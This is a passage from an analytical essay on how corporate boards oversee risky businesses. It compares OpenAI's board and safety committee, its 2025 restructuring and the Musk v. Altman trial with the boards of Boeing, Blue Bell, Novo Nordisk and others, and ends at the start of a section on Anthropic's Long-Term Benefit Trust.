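Many companies with dangerous products answer to regulators, and their boards have still failed. Delaware's duty to monitor addresses the kind of ignorance that OpenAI's directors complained about. The duty dates from a 1996 case involving the health care company Caremark. Shareholders rarely win these claims because they have to prove bad faith, and honest but poor oversight doesn't qualify. They must show that the directors either made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, or had one and knowingly ignored it.

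Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made only ice cream. In 2015 its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. The company recalled everything it had on sale, halted production and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A shareholder then obtained the board's minutes by using the right to inspect company records. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule about when managers had to report a problem. Managers had known of contamination at the plants for years, but nothing in the minutes suggested that they had told the directors.

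Blue Bell replied that it complied with food regulations and that managers kept the board informed about operations in general. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the board still needed its own system for monitoring a "mission critical" risk. The court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could proceed, so it assumed the shareholder's allegations were true. The case settled for $60 million.

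Boeing's directors faced a similar lawsuit after two of the company's 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The board's audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk, and no committee was responsible for aircraft safety. Employees' safety complaints had no regular route to the board. Managers mentioned safety only when they chose to, and mostly as a business matter. In September 2021, the Delaware Court of Chancery let the case go ahead on the claims that the directors had set up no proper system for monitoring safety and that they had then treated the first crash as a public relations problem instead of a warning about the aircraft. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

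BP's board regularly received safety data, but the data measured the wrong risk. An explosion at the company's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined BP's five American refineries and reported in January 2007. BP had been tracking injuries to individual workers, such as falls, and the numbers had been improving. Managers took this as a sign that the refineries were safe, but injury rates are a poor measure of the risk of an explosion, which depends on things like corroded pipes and overdue inspections. The panel found that the board had relied on what management presented and had not ensured that management ran an effective system for preventing such accidents.

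The panel wanted an independent monitor to report to BP's board for at least five years, and BP appointed one to cover its American refineries. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. An independent source of information can work as intended and still leave the board unaware of a danger elsewhere in the company.

These cases support part of the criticism of OpenAI's directors. If the directors had received regular reports from the Deployment Safety Board, they would have had official records to show Murati and Nadella instead of a secret memo. But no outsider was pushing them to ask for such reports. Shareholders could sue over the duties of the boards at Blue Bell and Boeing, but as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out, usually only the directors themselves or the state attorney general can do so for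 a nonprofit's board.

The same cases suggest that regulation alone would not be enough. Inspectors visited Blue Bell's plants and found problems. The Federal Aviation Administration had handed much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, so it depended on the company for information, much as the board did. The lawsuits came after people had died, and the settlement money went to the companies because shareholders sued on the companies' behalf.

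Leo Strine, who wrote the *Marchand* opinion as Delaware's chief justice, stresses that external rules on how corporations use AI remain important, and does not treat better boards as a replacement for them. He also warns against letting corporations undermine those rules (Strine 2025).

Boeing's board also shows that directors can remove a chief executive during a crisis. In December 2019 it dismissed Dennis Muilenburg and chose its chairman, David Calhoun, to succeed him. The workforce did not leave with Muilenburg. The reasons for his dismissal were already public, and Calhoun already knew the company. Boeing also had more than 150,000 employees, too many for any competitor to offer to hire them all. Regulators had helped the board by grounding the 737 MAX worldwide, so keeping Muilenburg no longer looked like the way to protect the business.

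### Nonprofit owners that kept control

Nonprofit control is much more common in northern Europe than in the United States. Foundations control some of Denmark's largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. In studies cited by Eldar and Ørberg, Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen find that these companies perform well financially even though no shareholder can threaten the owner.

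*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also cites this research for the findings that foundations better resist pressure from the business when their directors keep some distance from its managers, and when those directors think of themselves as the company's owners. OpenAI's nonprofit lacked that distance because, until 17 November 2023, half of its directors worked for the company they were supposed to oversee.

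But profits do not show that a foundation is serving its purpose. A Danish government survey in 1982 found that 64.4% of these foundations had given nothing away that year. The foundations had put 78% of their income towards building up their own finances. A law followed in 1984, and Danish regulators can now order a foundation to pay out more. In one case they objected when a foundation-owned company distributed only 6% of its surplus, with half of that going to the foundation's purposes. They rejected the foundation's argument that the company was investing in the business and making its own donations. Eldar and Ørberg conclude that regulation has largely solved the problem, which supports Toner and McCauley's view that good intentions need outside enforcement. But regulators can check a payment much more easily than they can judge whether an AI model is safe.

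The clearest recent use of a foundation's power came in 2025, at Novo Nordisk. The company had lost more than half its market value since the middle of 2024 as competitors caught up with its obesity drugs. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which held about 28% of the shares but 77% of the votes, wanted to change the board faster and more thoroughly than the directors did. On 21 October the company announced that its chairman, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors would step down. Shareholders elected their replacements on 14 November. The new chairman was Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had run Novo Nordisk for 16 years.

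The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced more directors than OpenAI's board did, and nobody reversed the decision. The company's managers already knew the successor, and the foundation's voting majority could not shrink if one person changed sides. But the foundation was asking for better commercial results, and Fried and Reiter argue that Novo Nordisk offers OpenAI's investors little comfort for this reason. Three of the foundation's four objectives are to support research and other good causes, and it needs the company's dividends to do so, so its interests are close to those of other shareholders. An owner that sacked the board to sell fewer drugs would have met far more resistance.

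The Hershey Company, an American chocolate maker, has an owner with a similar interest in profit. A charitable trust controls about 80% of the votes and uses its income to run a school. In December 2024 the trust rejected a takeover approach from the food company Mondelez as too low, and Hwang and Lund observe in *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) that the nonprofit "simply said no". The trust did not need a successor, engineers or anyone else at Hershey to carry out that decision.

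The trust was less successful when it tried to sell the company in 2002. Wrigley, the chewing gum company, offered $12.5 billion and promised to keep the local factories open. But people in the town where Hershey employed about 6,200 people were outraged, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to block the sale. A judge issued a temporary injunction, the trust gave up the plan, and its board was later overhauled. Public officials can evidently overrule a nonprofit that has nearly all the votes. But they were mainly protecting local jobs, and a regulator under pressure from voters might protect an AI company's jobs too.

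DNV in Norway and Lloyd's Register in Britain, which check the safety of ships and energy equipment, have a purpose closer to OpenAI's. Each belongs to a foundation that holds all the votes, puts the profits into safety work and exists to promote high standards. Customers pay for the companies' judgment because they trust it, so strictness is part of the service, whereas OpenAI's board might have to hold back the product that OpenAI sells.

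Eldar and Ørberg also mention Cafédirect, a British fair-trade coffee company, and Triodos, a Dutch bank that lends to social enterprises. Nonprofits control both companies, although outsiders can buy shares in either. Fried and Reiter believe only three companies have ever combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's. Cafédirect and Triodos suggest that milder versions of the conflict are manageable. Their investors knew they were investing in a social enterprise, and nobody expected either company to become one of the most valuable in the world.

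### A mission board without control of the business

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is a test case for giving a board authority over a company's mission while somebody else runs the business. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let the company have a separate board. Independent directors, who chose their own successors, controlled this board and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever kept control of operations and finances.

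The two sides settled their conflicts in private for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they thought sales there contradicted the mission. Several American states sold their Unilever securities in response, and customers organised boycotts. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, and its chief executive resigned during the dispute. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what he needed to keep selling Ben & Jerry's ice cream permanently, so the directors' announcement had made the sales they objected to harder to stop.

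Fried and Reiter treat this case as a warning about guardians who go too far. Their general argument rests on only two failures, and Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. The case also suggests that experience and early notice are not enough when a company can act without its board. The directors had twenty years of experience with Unilever and announced their decision well before the licence ran out. Unilever could still arrange the sales without them, so they lost without any employee having to threaten to resign.

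### What separated the boards that won from those that lost

| Who acted | Votes | Could the staff leave together? | Dominant partner | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's directors, 2023 | Four of six, with none to spare | Yes, to Microsoft | Microsoft | Weeks, in secret, with no permanent successor | Altman returned within five days |
| Boeing's board, 2019 | The whole board | No | None | Months, with a successor on the board | Muilenburg stayed out |
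| Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025 | About 77% | No | None | A former chief executive ready to take over | The new board took office |
| Hershey's trust, 2002 | A large majority | No | None | Months of negotiation | A court stopped the sale |
| Ben & Jerry's directors, 2021 | A majority of a board with limited powers | No | Unilever | Long experience and advance notice | Unilever restored the sales |

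Every group in the table had enough votes to make its decision. Votes alone were enough for a refusal such as Hershey's in 2024, but a dismissal also requires employees to keep working afterwards. Unlike OpenAI's directors, the Novo Nordisk Foundation could count on that, because Novo Nordisk's employees had no single employer they could all move to and no obvious reason to prefer the old board.

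A dominant partner did the most to undermine a board. Only two companies in the table, OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, had one, and in both cases the partner bypassed the board and made its decision ineffective. Microsoft offered jobs to the people OpenAI's board needed, and Unilever dealt directly with Ben & Jerry's licensee. This supports the view that OpenAI's directors depended too much on others. However, five cases chosen because they are well documented cannot establish a rule, and the two companies had little else in common.

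Preparation mattered too, but its effect is harder to separate from that of the other factors. Boeing and the Novo Nordisk Foundation both had a respected successor ready and a reason that outsiders could understand. OpenAI's directors had neither. Handling the dismissal better might have kept Sutskever on their side and persuaded some employees not to sign the letter, but it would not have removed Microsoft's offer. A well-explained dismissal might have succeeded, but it would still have depended on how Nadella and a few senior researchers responded. An article in Lawfare that draws on Tallarita's work similarly concludes that a lab's internal safety teams will not last unless something in the lab's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive.

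None of these boards faced the situation that most worries Toner and McCauley, in which a company is about to earn a fortune from a product its directors believe is dangerous, so the comparisons cannot show that every board would give way. They do suggest that regulation could help, because a safety rule that binds only one company loses its force when the staff move to another, whereas a law can apply to both companies. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that guardians do little good by abandoning a project if competitors without guardians take it up.

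Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. Such a committee could have given OpenAI's directors better information about the company's models. But the requirement would not have applied to Microsoft, which was not a startup, so it would not have covered any researchers who moved there in November 2023.

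## 2024 to May 2026: the new board, the restructuring and the trial

### The WilmerHale inquiry

The November 2023 settlement provided for an inquiry into Altman's removal, and on 8 December a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, their advisers and OpenAI executives. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a six-paragraph summary of the findings.

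WilmerHale traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman. It found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had hurried, without giving key stakeholders notice, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns.

WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not oblige the board to dismiss him, but the directors could still have had good reason to do so. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, took the finding to mean that the directors should not have fired him, which goes beyond the published wording. WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's public statement, which said Altman had not been consistently candid, gave the directors' real reasons. That conclusion does not establish whether Altman had misled them, which a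 board that was keeping him would most need to know.

OpenAI did not publish a full report. Its summary describes several briefings to the special committee but mentions no written report. As Gerut pointed out, the summary also never explains what had destroyed the trust. Critics complained that the review covered little beyond the dismissal and that the summary served mainly to clear Altman. The special committee said that WilmerHale had the authority and resources for a comprehensive review, and that many employees and former directors had cooperated.

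Briefings may be enough for directors who have a single decision to make, and they protect witnesses who still work for the person under investigation, but they are much less useful later. Of the eight independent directors whom OpenAI listed in May 2025, five had joined on the day it announced the inquiry's results or afterwards. A written report would help them judge whether a new complaint about Altman's candour fitted an old pattern.

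Altman rejoined the board on the same day in March. The board also elected Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. It tightened its conflict of interest policy, created a Mission & Strategy Committee and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline addressed a gap, since McCauley had learned of the release in India only because an employee approached her after a meeting. But OpenAI's announcement did not make clear whether reports would go to the directors or to management.

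Microsoft held a non-voting observer's seat on the board for less than a year and gave it up in July 2024, according to OpenAI.

### A committee that can delay a release

On 28 May 2024 OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Jan Leike, who had helped lead the company's research on keeping future AI systems under human control, had just resigned. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that OpenAI had neglected "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". Taylor chaired the committee, and the other directors on it were D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. They had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board. The committee was a weak check because Altman, as a member, would help judge launches he was responsible for as chief executive.

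The committee recommended its own independence, and the board agreed in September. TIME reported that Altman, Taylor and several of the company's technical and policy experts left the committee. Its new chairman was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and works mostly on AI safety. He had joined the board only in August (OpenAI, 2024). His appointment partly addressed Rosie Campbell's criticism that the post-crisis directors lacked safety experience. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency.

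OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the committee's role. Company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations of every major model, and together with the full board it can delay a launch until OpenAI has dealt with its concerns. It receives regular reports on current and future models and on problems that appear after release, and it talks to representatives of the safety and security teams. It also approves the framework for deciding whether a model is ready. These powers were close to the "second key" that Altman had proposed to Musk in 2015, although neither man now held them.

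The committee had a clearer job than any earlier part of the board, but it still depended on management for most of its information. Removing the staff experts made the committee more independent and left it with four part-time directors, only one of whom specialized in AI safety.

At the 2026 trial, Kolter testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information before a final review had held up models on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript, adds that Kolter reported no pushback. This is the best public evidence that an OpenAI board committee has changed what the company did on safety grounds, but the public does not know which models were delayed, for how long or why. Management may have accepted the delays because it respected the committee, or because they did little harm to the business. Kolter's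 account does not show whether the committee could withstand the kind of opposition that defeated the directors in 2023.

OpenAI was closing some of its safety teams in the same period. The Superalignment team, where Leike had worked, studied how to keep advanced AI in line with human values and under human control. Campbell's AGI Readiness team studied the wider risks of AGI, including the danger that a few companies would control most of the technology. According to The Mendocino Voice, Campbell testified that she heard at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both teams, although Leike had already left the Superalignment team in May. OpenAI gave the staff a chance to find other jobs there. Campbell saw none that would let her continue her work, and told the jury that the mission would be difficult to achieve without that work.

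OpenAI had said in September that it was reorganising its research, safety and policy teams to work together more closely. Safety researchers who work beside product engineers may well have more influence on a launch than a separate team that nobody consults. But the closures also deprived the SSC of teams that had no product to launch and so were a good source of unwelcome information. The committee had few other sources outside management's control.

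### The rules for releasing a model

The committee oversees OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. The framework covers AI capabilities that could cause "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2025 version prioritizes testing three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

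The decision on a model passes through several hands:

1. OpenAI's staff test the model and write a report on its capabilities.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different departments, decides whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level and recommends safeguards.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has chosen, accepts or rejects the recommendations.
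4. The SSC oversees that decision and can demand reports. The board can reverse the decision.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examined how binding these provisions are. It used a method from the study of how objects shape behaviour, which separates what a thing demands or refuses from what it requests, encourages, discourages or allows. People can work around everything except a demand or a refusal. The paper found that the framework requests some safety tests but demands none. The framework prioritises testing in only 3 of the 24 categories of AI risk in a database compiled at MIT.

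They also argue that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with a "Medium" capability for severe harm. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels from the 2025 version because, it said, they had played no part in its operations. It had already released its o1 model with a "Medium" rating for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion.

Their most serious finding is that the chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group, decides its resources, can overrule it and can act without it. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

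Part of the analysis is too harsh. Coggins and colleagues criticize the framework for being materially just a PDF file, but by that standard no company policy could guarantee anything. They also state that Altman still co-led the SSC, citing the May 2024 announcement, but he had left the committee a year before they wrote, so it was more independent than they assumed.

Their point about the chief executive still holds after these corrections. Under the framework, the board can reverse a decision "where necessary", so management can launch a model unless the directors object. Kolter's mention of a final review suggests, however, that in practice the committee sees major models before release.

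### The plan to end nonprofit control

While the committee was being formed, OpenAI was preparing to end the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI later said that many investors had refused to join its recent funding rounds because the capped-profit company did not offer ordinary shares. Those who did invest made their money conditional on a new structure. OpenAI also cited its competitors' spending plans for 2025, which were $75 billion at Google and up to $65 billion at Meta.

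On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that a new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control" its business. The nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charity in fields such as health care, education and science. It would own shares in the PBC, which the press valued at about $30 billion, but would have only a minority shareholder's powers. Its directors, however concerned about safety, would have had no authority to stop a model.

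The opposition began before the announcement. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan came out. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and that OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. Her office hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

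Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* urged both officials to stop the plan. Altman had told Congress in 2023 that OpenAI's governance safeguards were important to its mission, and the letter's signatories asked how the same safeguards had become obstacles by 2024. On 9 April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations separately petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

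OpenAI changed course on 5 May 2025. The business would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would keep control of it. OpenAI attributed the decision to consultations with civic leaders and both attorneys general, while Jennings's office credited its own "engagement and prompting". The two accounts are compatible. The attorneys general had the most leverage because they had an undisputed right to go to court.

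The consumer group Public Citizen asked the attorneys general to reject the new plan. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, regardless of the nonprofit's formal rights.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted the restructuring on 27 and 28 October 2025, after OpenAI agreed to a list of conditions. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the plan in court because his office had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets.

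### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has 28 clauses, and Delaware obtained very similar commitments. Several clauses are legal formalities or concern matters such as the location of OpenAI's headquarters. The others can be set against the four conditions that a safety controller has to meet, which are a goal, the ability to act, a model of the process and the ability to observe it:

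| Clause | What OpenAI agreed to | Condition it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Through its Class N shares, the Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them | Ability to act |
| 3–5 | The PBC has the Foundation's mission and publishes the Charter as its principles, and the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public | Goal |
| 7 | The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create most kinds of new shares that can elect directors | Ability to act |
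| 8 | In safety and security matters, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission | Goal |
| 9 and 11 | The SSC belongs to the Foundation, has an "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions, and can halt a release | Ability to act |
| 10 | The SSC's chair does not sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get | Ability to observe |
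| 13 | The PBC gives the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees without charge | Ability to observe, model of the process |
| 14 | Within a year, a second director will serve only on the Foundation's board | Goal |
| 15–16 | Most PBC directors are independent, and only independent directors sit on its audit, pay and nominating committees | Goal |
| 17–19 | OpenAI reports to the public every year, meets California officials regularly and gives them 21 days' notice of certain changes | Ability of officials to observe |

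Clause 8 sets directors a much better goal than the balancing that ordinary PBC law requires. If delaying a model by a month would make it safer but cost the company $1 billion, the directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh that loss against the benefit. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider the shareholders' loss at all.

The memorandum does not define safety and security matters, except to include everything the SSC decides. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. The rule might also not cover a funding deal that depends on rapid growth, even though such a deal could put pressure on every later safety decision.

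The Charter's status is also uncertain. An attorney in Jennings's office called it "one of the key concessions". But OpenAI did not write the Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that the promise is not legally binding unless it is there.

**The ability to act.** Clause 11 lets the SSC halt a release even when the model is within the Preparedness Framework's risk thresholds. Clause 9 may matter more. If it means the PBC needs the committee's approval, a model stays unreleased while the committee is silent, whereas under the framework the release can go ahead. It is unclear whether the clause requires approval, because it describes the committee's right as "consistent with current practice", and that practice may have been only a power to delay. The details are in a board resolution of 15 September 2024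 and a contract between the Foundation and the PBC, neither of which OpenAI has published.

A halt to releases is also the only drastic step named in clause 11. The committee oversees the development of models as well as their deployment, so it can presumably order safeguards during training or internal testing. But whether it could stop a training run depends on the unpublished documents.

OpenAI had told Bonta in May that the Foundation would be able to remove PBC directors "at any time, for any reason". The Foundation does have that power, but Not For Private Gain found in the certificate of incorporation that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months.

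Such a vote would have been difficult to win in October 2025. If the Foundation had voted its 26% against the removal, the other shareholders, who held 74%, would have needed about 90% of their votes to pass it (66.7 ÷ 74). Without Microsoft's 27%, they could not have reached two-thirds. The protection weakens as OpenAI issues new shares. If the Foundation's stake fell to 15%, the others would need only about 78% of their votes.

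The restructuring also took away some powers the board had held in 2023. The nonprofit no longer manages the business through a general partner, and it lost its claim to profits above the caps. According to Not For Private Gain, Microsoft's licence no longer excludes AGI, so the board cannot cut Microsoft off from new technology by declaring that OpenAI has reached AGI.

None of the clauses deals with the dependence on staff and computers that defeated the directors in 2023. Employees still hold equity, and a large partner could still hire them. However, a committee that refuses a release needs much less from the staff than a board that replaces a popular chief executive, because the staff only have to not release the model.

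**Observation and the process model.** Clause 10 entitles Kolter to the information that the PBC's directors regularly receive and to anything else they are given about safety. It does not entitle him to hear about a failed test if managers don't tell the PBC's board. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, managers who disagree with the board may prefer to keep quiet.

Clause 13 could fill this gap because it lets the Foundation ask for access to the models and to the people who test them. If the two sides disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, its board decides. But the Foundation needs people who know what to ask for and how to interpret the answers. Not For Private Gain argues that part-time directors cannot do this alone for a company with thousands of employees, and that the SSC needs full-time staff and outside experts.

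The memorandum makes Bonta's office a controller above the board. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the office twice a year, and senior PBC executives must be available every quarter. OpenAI must notify the office before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a weakening of the Class N shares. It must also report any material change to the SSC's powers in advance. A San Francisco court would hear disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

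These rights protect the structure better than they protect any particular safety decision. Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the transactions that require notice, but not to review a model's safety tests. OpenAI does not have to tell him when the SSC approves a risky release, and most of what he learns at the regular meetings will come from OpenAI.

### The same people on two boards

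Except for Kolter, the Foundation and the PBC had the same directors when the restructuring took effect. As Foundation directors, they appoint and supervise the PBC's board, so they supervise themselves. Not For Private Gain warns that if they are loyal mainly to the PBC, the power to hire and fire its directors is "effectively meaningless" as a safeguard. That power would then mostly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to defend against a takeover bid from Musk.

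Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about the two delays is some evidence against that claim, although he did not describe the Foundation overruling managers who were determined to go ahead.

OpenAI had replied to critics of its governance that most of its directors were independent and had broad experience. The agreements add a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, to be in place within a year, and annual training for directors who serve on both boards. Oddly, the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide this training, which is meant to teach directors that their duty is to the mission. Similarly, the memorandum's signature block for the nonprofit names a deputy general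 counsel of OpenAI OpCo, the operating company.

Jennings maintained that the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security", and warned that her office was willing to go to court. Clause 8 partly supports her. On safety questions, directors have to put the mission first on either board, so their two roles do not conflict. Overlap also helps with information, since directors who sit on both boards hear everything that management tells the PBC. The conflict is more serious when they have to decide whether something is a safety question, or whether to dismiss a PBC director who neglects safety, since they would then be judging a colleague or themselves.

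Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave critics another reason for concern when he testified at the trial. A lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He answered that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was right that the nonprofit does not do research, but he did not mention that the agreements also give it the final say on safety.

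The Foundation has a financial conflict too. It holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, that takes effect if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could make the Foundation favour speed when caution would serve the public better. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of nearly 17% a year. Holding back one model for a month would hardly affect the chance of reaching that target, but a decision to stop competing, as the Charter might require, could make the warrant worthless. Clause 8 forbids the PBC's directors to consider stockholders' financial interests in a safety decision, and the same rule applies to the SSC's members. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the directors and members had obeyed it.

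### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit tested whether a private donor could enforce the duties of a nonprofit's board. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, and he sued in 2024, saying it had betrayed its mission. The jury heard two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A charitable trust arises when someone gives money for a specific charitable purpose and the recipient becomes legally bound to use it that way. Musk argued that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had broken such a trust and enriched themselves by building a for-profit business. He also sued Microsoft.

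Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had considered the trust claim in March 2025, when Musk asked her to block the restructuring. She refused because whether his donations had created a trust was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. If they had, she wrote, the balance would "certainly tip" towards him. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that donors could not control a decision like the restructuring without a binding contract. She compared them to parents who cannot decide whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking.

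OpenAI (2025) tried to end the case before trial, arguing that there was no charitable trust to enforce and that Musk had no standing, meaning no legal right to bring the claim. The U.S. District Court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* let the case continue. The judge found the evidence unclear but noted Musk's claim that he had given the money on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported in January 2026 that she ruled that donating through an intermediary did not deprive him of standing.

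David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, gave the testimony most directly relevant to the board. He told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important tasks, and that directors may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. On this view, the 2023 directors had at least acted within their role.

Schizer also criticised Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and the restructuring of 2025. He testified that in both cases the nonprofit gave up significant value without properly evaluating what it received in return. Here too, his opinion depended on facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove. OpenAI's lawyer, Randall Jackson, pointed out that Schizer knew nothing about AI and could not value OpenAI's technology. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand AI to know a board's responsibilities.

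Jackson then asked whether OpenAI lacked the money to pursue any part of its mission, given that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion. Schizer answered that it could have had more if the board had done its duty. Both men were talking about money, and even a fair price for the nonprofit's rights would not show whether its directors could stop an unsafe model. The judge had ruled that AI's threat to human survival was outside the scope of the trial.

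Altman denied that he and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity". In testimony reported in Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, he said only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. He added that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI himself and pass that control to his children.

Musk asked for up to $134 billion, to go to OpenAI's charity, and for Altman's removal from the board. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he also wanted the court to end OpenAI's for-profit status. Such an order could have changed who controlled OpenAI more than anything the directors did in 2023.

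On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) confirms that this finding applied to both the trust claim and the unjust enrichment claim. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and said that substantial evidence supported it. The claims against Microsoft also failed. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the timing questions on their verdict form and did not decide the accusations themselves. Musk announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

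The jury therefore did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether the directors had neglected their duties in the Microsoft deal or the restructuring. A donor who sued sooner might still succeed, but would first have to show that the gift came with binding terms. Most people whom an unsafe model could harm have never given OpenAI anything, so they could not sue as donors.

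The attorneys general do not face that obstacle, because the law gives them standing to challenge what a nonprofit does with its assets. Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* quotes the legal scholar Michael Dorff, who considered this unremarkable but found it unusual that, in OpenAI's case, an attorney general "might actually do something about it".

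## Anthropic's trust and the boards of other AI developers

OpenAI's restructuring left nearly the same people on two boards, one of which supervises the other. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gives the supervising role to a separate group, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has up to five trustees, who choose most of Anthropic's directors but do not run the company or have a financial stake in it. The trust was two months old when OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic in November 2023.

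### The trustees and their directors

Anthropic announced the trust on 19 September 2023 and described it as an experiment. The company picked the first five trustees: Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND; Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher; Zach Robinson, who ran a charity in the effective altruism movement; and Kanika Bahl and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who led global health organisations. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, although the LessWrong writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, points out that unpublished rules may limit whom they can choose.

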